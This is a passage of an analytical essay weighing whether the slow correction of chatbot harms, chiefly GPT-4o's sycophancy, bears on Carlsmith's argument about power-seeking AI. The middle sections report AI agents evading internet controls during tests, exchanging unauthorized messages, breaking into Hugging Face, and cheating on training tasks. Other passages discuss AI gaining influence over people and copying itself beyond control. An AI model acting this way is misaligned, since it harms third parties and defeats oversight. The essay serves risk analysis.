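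OpenAI kept GPT-4o available partly because people wanted it, even after Altman had acknowledged the harm. GPT-4o was not superintelligent and the stakes were much lower, but this is the kind of decision Carlsmith has in mind. But what happened was only partly a commercial choice. OpenAI wanted people to enjoy using ChatGPT, and training it on users' approval encouraged that, but it also encouraged ChatGPT to endorse delusions, which OpenAI did not want.

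### Whether the harm continued

In tests of successive OpenAI models, harmful replies became much rarer. So on an optimistic reading, the third premise describes a correction that was under way and took less than a year. This is a fair account of OpenAI's models but not of xAI's, which still endorsed delusions in most of the replies tested in 2026. Whether a correction that takes most of a year counts as a success depends on how much damage the failure can do in that time.

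Selection is a more serious problem for the argument, because failures that continue get more attention than those fixed quickly. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and quickly paused its internal model for long tasks. Few people will remember the pause, and companies have presumably fixed many other faults before any outsider noticed them. Suppose developers correct 95 of every 100 harmful behaviors within a week. The other five could still lead to news stories and lawsuits for years, and someone who had heard only of those five would conclude that companies don't fix harmful behaviors.

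Nobody has a full list of failures, so the chatbot record can't show how often correction works. It can show that publicly known failures sometimes go uncorrected for months, which matters if every dangerous failure has to be corrected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people have a 95 percent chance of correcting each dangerous failure in time, and that 20 such failures occur. The chance that they correct all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that people learn nothing from one to the next. An optimist would reject the second assumption, and could add that most of the missed failures would probably fall well short of catastrophe.

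### Systems that were not seeking power

The fourth premise, that the same causes would delay correction in worse cases, is the hardest to defend. One objection is that chatbot flattery is the wrong kind of failure to learn from, because it was not an attempt to gain power over anyone.

Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He also distinguishes wanting power from being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. AI systems would cause the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument only if they cared so little about people that they were willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve their goals. Thorstad argues that no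 known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to this.

Part of his evidence comes from GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. A good answer to a single question shows that a model can identify the right action, but GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long conversations, so such answers are not very reassuring about how it would act after a thousand messages.

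Thorstad's main point holds despite this criticism. GPT-4o often behaved badly in long conversations, but nothing in its behavior suggests that it was seeking power. Anyone who doubted in 2024 that AI systems would seek power therefore has little reason to change their mind because of the chatbot cases.

The chatbot cases are evidence about how people respond once a system misbehaves. The delays in correcting the harms came from human decisions, such as which version to release, whether to search conversations for signs of distress, and when to withdraw a model. Similar people under similar pressures would make those decisions about a more dangerous system.

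A system that did seek power would also be harder to correct. Carlsmith compares it with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He lists influence over people among the ways an AI system might gain or keep power, and he expects a system trying to get itself released might appeal to people's concern for its welfare. GPT-4o's admirers campaigned to save it, which seems to have helped keep it in use. There is no evidence that the model planned this, and a model that set out to win supporters could probably win more of them.

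### Whether a frightening failure would bring a faster response

A weakness of the reply that people make the decisions is that people try harder when they are frightened. Aschenbrenner relied on this point in much of his 2021 review of Carlsmith's report. He granted that AI might do as much damage as climate change, and that people might not worry much about a system that was only subtly misaligned. But he thought they would very likely stop a system that was trying to take over, much as countries united against the Nazis even though they later failed to deal with climate change.

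Aschenbrenner also thought that societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology. Authorities had stopped using Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine because of extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. In 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He believed such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more. The first country to run them would have gained a large advantage over its rivals.

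The chatbot record is roughly what one should expect if Aschenbrenner is right. Flattery is subtle and many users enjoy it, so companies were slow to remove it. The record is weak evidence against him because he never predicted that people would promptly correct every failure.

His vaccine examples may not carry over to AI, however. Medical regulators can keep a vaccine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, so people who want it released sooner have to argue for that. OpenAI did not need an American regulator's approval to release GPT-4o, so the burden of making a case fell mostly on people who wanted to restrict it.

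In reply to Aschenbrenner's comments, Carlsmith agreed that caution about new technology was some comfort, but cited gain-of-function research as a counterexample. He also doubted that people would correct every AI power grab short of a world takeover. An AI system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money there, or persuade a company to do its bidding. He thought such a failure might simply join "the background set of many problems that the world is dealing with". This description also fits the chatbot harms for much of 2025.

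Carlsmith's other doubt was about timing. A failure could bring about a worldwide halt only if it frightened governments enough to unite them but came from a system too weak to succeed. He suspected that few systems would fall within that range.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had a much more alarming failure in July 2026, which it describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During internal cybersecurity tests, its AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

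A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. The company linked its agents to the break-in the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning (a type of training) on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its response had significantly set back its research.

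This response was far stronger than OpenAI's response to the harms from GPT-4o, and no lawsuit was needed to prompt it. It fits Aschenbrenner's prediction well.

The weeks before the alert fit it less well. As early as late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent leaving unauthorized messages for other agents and cases of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after the agents' heavy activity caused an outage, the security team blocked one route it knew about and later rebuilt the affected system. The tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again. The leaders of the July 5 response had not grasped how important the other team's observations were. Their repair was a band-aid in Carlsmith's sense, because it did not change the agents' behavior.

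OpenAI also had software that could have raised the alarm. It was already using it to monitor the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It later found that the version in use in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that version may have been better than the one available in July. Similarly, OpenAI had classifiers for emotional dependence but had not used them on ChatGPT.

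The table compares the two responses.

| | GPT-4o's sycophancy | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Early sign inside OpenAI | March 2025: users' strange emails | Late May 2026: unauthorized messages and internet access |
| Main remedy | August 7, 2025: GPT-5 becomes the default | July 19, 2026: OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| Lag | Over 4 months | About 8 weeks |
| Public attachment to the model | Strong | None, because the main model was internal |
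| What outside researchers could study | Mostly donated chat logs and the public product | The agents' records, at OpenAI's offices |

The eight-week delay happened mainly because information did not reach the people who could act on it, as had happened with Allan Brooks's messages to OpenAI's support staff. The causes named in the fourth premise don't explain the delay very well, because OpenAI was not selling the agents' misconduct and nobody defended it. Poor communication inside a company can delay the correction of almost any failure, so adding it as a cause strengthens the fourth premise.

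But the circumstances after July 19 made a quick response unusually easy. The victim was a technology company that had noticed the intrusion and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI's own alert. Once OpenAI looked at its records, it could hardly deny that its agents were responsible. No customers depended on the internal model, so OpenAI could restrict access to it without upsetting anyone. The break-in is good evidence that a company can act fast under these conditions, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a similar failure came from a product that millions of people used at work.

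Politicians and courts got involved sooner than they had with ChatGPT. In September Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to have continued the tests after detecting the behavior, and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A public interest law group sued on September 29, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

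California sued OpenAI on November 16, less than four months after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Florida, the first state to sue over ChatGPT, did so about nine months after Raine's parents sued. OpenAI said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Suing sooner does not by itself correct a failure, and OpenAI had adopted its main remedies before any of these people acted.

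Outsiders were also able to examine this failure more closely. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Two were from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR has since argued that finding the root causes of such incidents requires much deeper access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

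### Warnings that look like success

The early signs of a more dangerous failure could be profitable, diffuse and disputed, as the chatbot harms were, rather than as obvious as a break-in.

When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, it found that agents had increasingly looked for ways to cheat on their tasks, and that training had reinforced this. An agent that cheats successfully gets a higher score, so the company's own measurements could have shown the cheating as progress. HH's sycophancy had looked like progress in A/B tests for a similar reason.

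Persistence is another example, because customers will pay for an agent that keeps going when a task is hard, and the same quality can lead it to ignore a restriction. If these agents slightly overstepped their instructions in one of every ten thousand office tasks, each customer would see at most a few odd mistakes. People could also reasonably disagree about whether the agent had disobeyed or had misunderstood an ambiguous request.

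On the other hand, OpenAI delayed the more persistent GPT-6.1 Astra after the Hugging Face incident, which may be an example of a warning shot working as optimists hope. OpenAI also now requires staff to pause an agent's activity after the most severe alerts about its behavior, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the company follows this rule, it will no longer let a system continue because people disagree about what such an alert means. A similar rule would have been useful in 2025, when OpenAI left GPT-4o running while it worked out how serious the harm was.

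### What a delay of months allows

A delay is more dangerous if the system, or its successors, become much more capable in the meantime. Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles at a steady rate. Then:

growth during the delay = 2^(length of delay ÷ doubling time)

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for 187 days after it restored the model. To use two invented growth rates, an AI ability that doubles every six months would roughly double during a delay of that length, while one that doubles every two months would grow more than eightfold. In the second case, a company that took six months to respond would face a very different problem from the one it first noticed.

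Chatbots are also unusually easy to withdraw. Removing GPT-4o was technically as easy for OpenAI in February 2026 as in August 2025, though the delay may have seriously harmed some users. An AI system that had copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control might be impossible to recall after a week.

That difference makes a delay of months much worse in the dangerous case, but it also makes the chatbot delays less informative, because a company that knows it can act later has less reason to hurry. OpenAI might act faster if it thought it was about to lose its only chance to act. The July response offers some support for this, though by then the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week.

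### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how much the chatbot record should matter. Suppose that someone starts out 60 percent confident that people will reliably correct serious AI failures. They think that a record like this one had a 30 percent chance of occurring if correction is reliable, and a 70 percent chance if it isn't. Their new confidence in reliable correction is:

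(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39 percent

That is a large drop, but it takes for granted that chatbot failures are a good guide to more dangerous ones. Suppose that there is only an even chance of this. If the cases do transfer, confidence falls to 39 percent, and if they don't, it stays at 60. The average is:

0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 60 ≈ 50 percent

(Averaging is correct as long as the record itself gives no clue about whether the cases transfer.)

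All the inputs are illustrative, and the objections about selection directly affect one of them. If persistent failures attract nearly all the attention, a bad-looking record is fairly likely even when correction is usually reliable. Raising the probability of such a record in that case from 30 to 50 percent gives 52 percent if the cases transfer and about 56 percent after averaging, so the record would hardly change this person's mind.

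A pessimist could make the opposite mistake by counting each company separately. Treating Replika, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI as four independent pieces of evidence, each with the same 30 and 70 percent, would reduce the original 60 percent to about 5 percent. But these companies faced similar incentives under similar laws, often at the same time, so much of the evidence from the second case was already available from the first.

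A fall from 60 to 50 percent seems a reasonable update if the starting point was reasonable, but it doesn't much change the practical conclusion. Someone who is 60 percent confident that failures will be reliably corrected already thinks there is a 40 percent chance they won't be, which is far too high for a plan with no other protection. Someone who started at 99 percent would learn more from the chatbot cases, which are hard to reconcile with the belief that companies nearly always act promptly once the public knows about a harm.

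### The effect on Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows his figures, the result of raising the fifth probability from 40 to 50 percent, and Aschenbrenner's figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith, with the fifth premise at 50% | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 25% |
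| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| All six | 5.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

Carlsmith gives the fifth premise a 40 percent probability, which leaves a 60 percent chance that the failure stops short of disempowering humanity. If the chatbot cases reduce that 60 percent to 50, his total rises by a quarter, from about 5 percent to about 6. That increase is small compared with his own uncertainty. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

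It may also be wrong to apply most of the adjustment to the fifth premise. By that stage in the argument, AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion in damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Governments would surely respond to that differently than to a flattering chatbot. The chatbot cases are closer to the earlier period, when people see limited failures and have to decide whether to act.

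That period affects the fourth premise. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any failure so costly, and he gives the premise only 65 percent partly because people might respond to those warnings well enough to prevent such a failure. Raising the fourth premise to 75 percent and leaving the fifth unchanged brings the total to about 5.9 percent. Raising both brings it to about 7.4 percent.

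Aschenbrenner's total is much lower partly because he was optimistic about correction, but more because of his other disagreements. He doubted that such systems would be possible by 2070 and thought a world run by AI might not be so bad. If he accepted Carlsmith's figures for everything except the fifth premise, his total would be about 2.6 percent.

Other reviewers thought Carlsmith's estimates were too low. Soares wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5 percent was "much too low". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave the fifth premise alone a probability of 95 percent. A change of ten percentage points because of the chatbot cases is modest compared with these disagreements.

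Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022 but gave no new figures for the separate premises. The chatbot cases cannot have been the reason, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.
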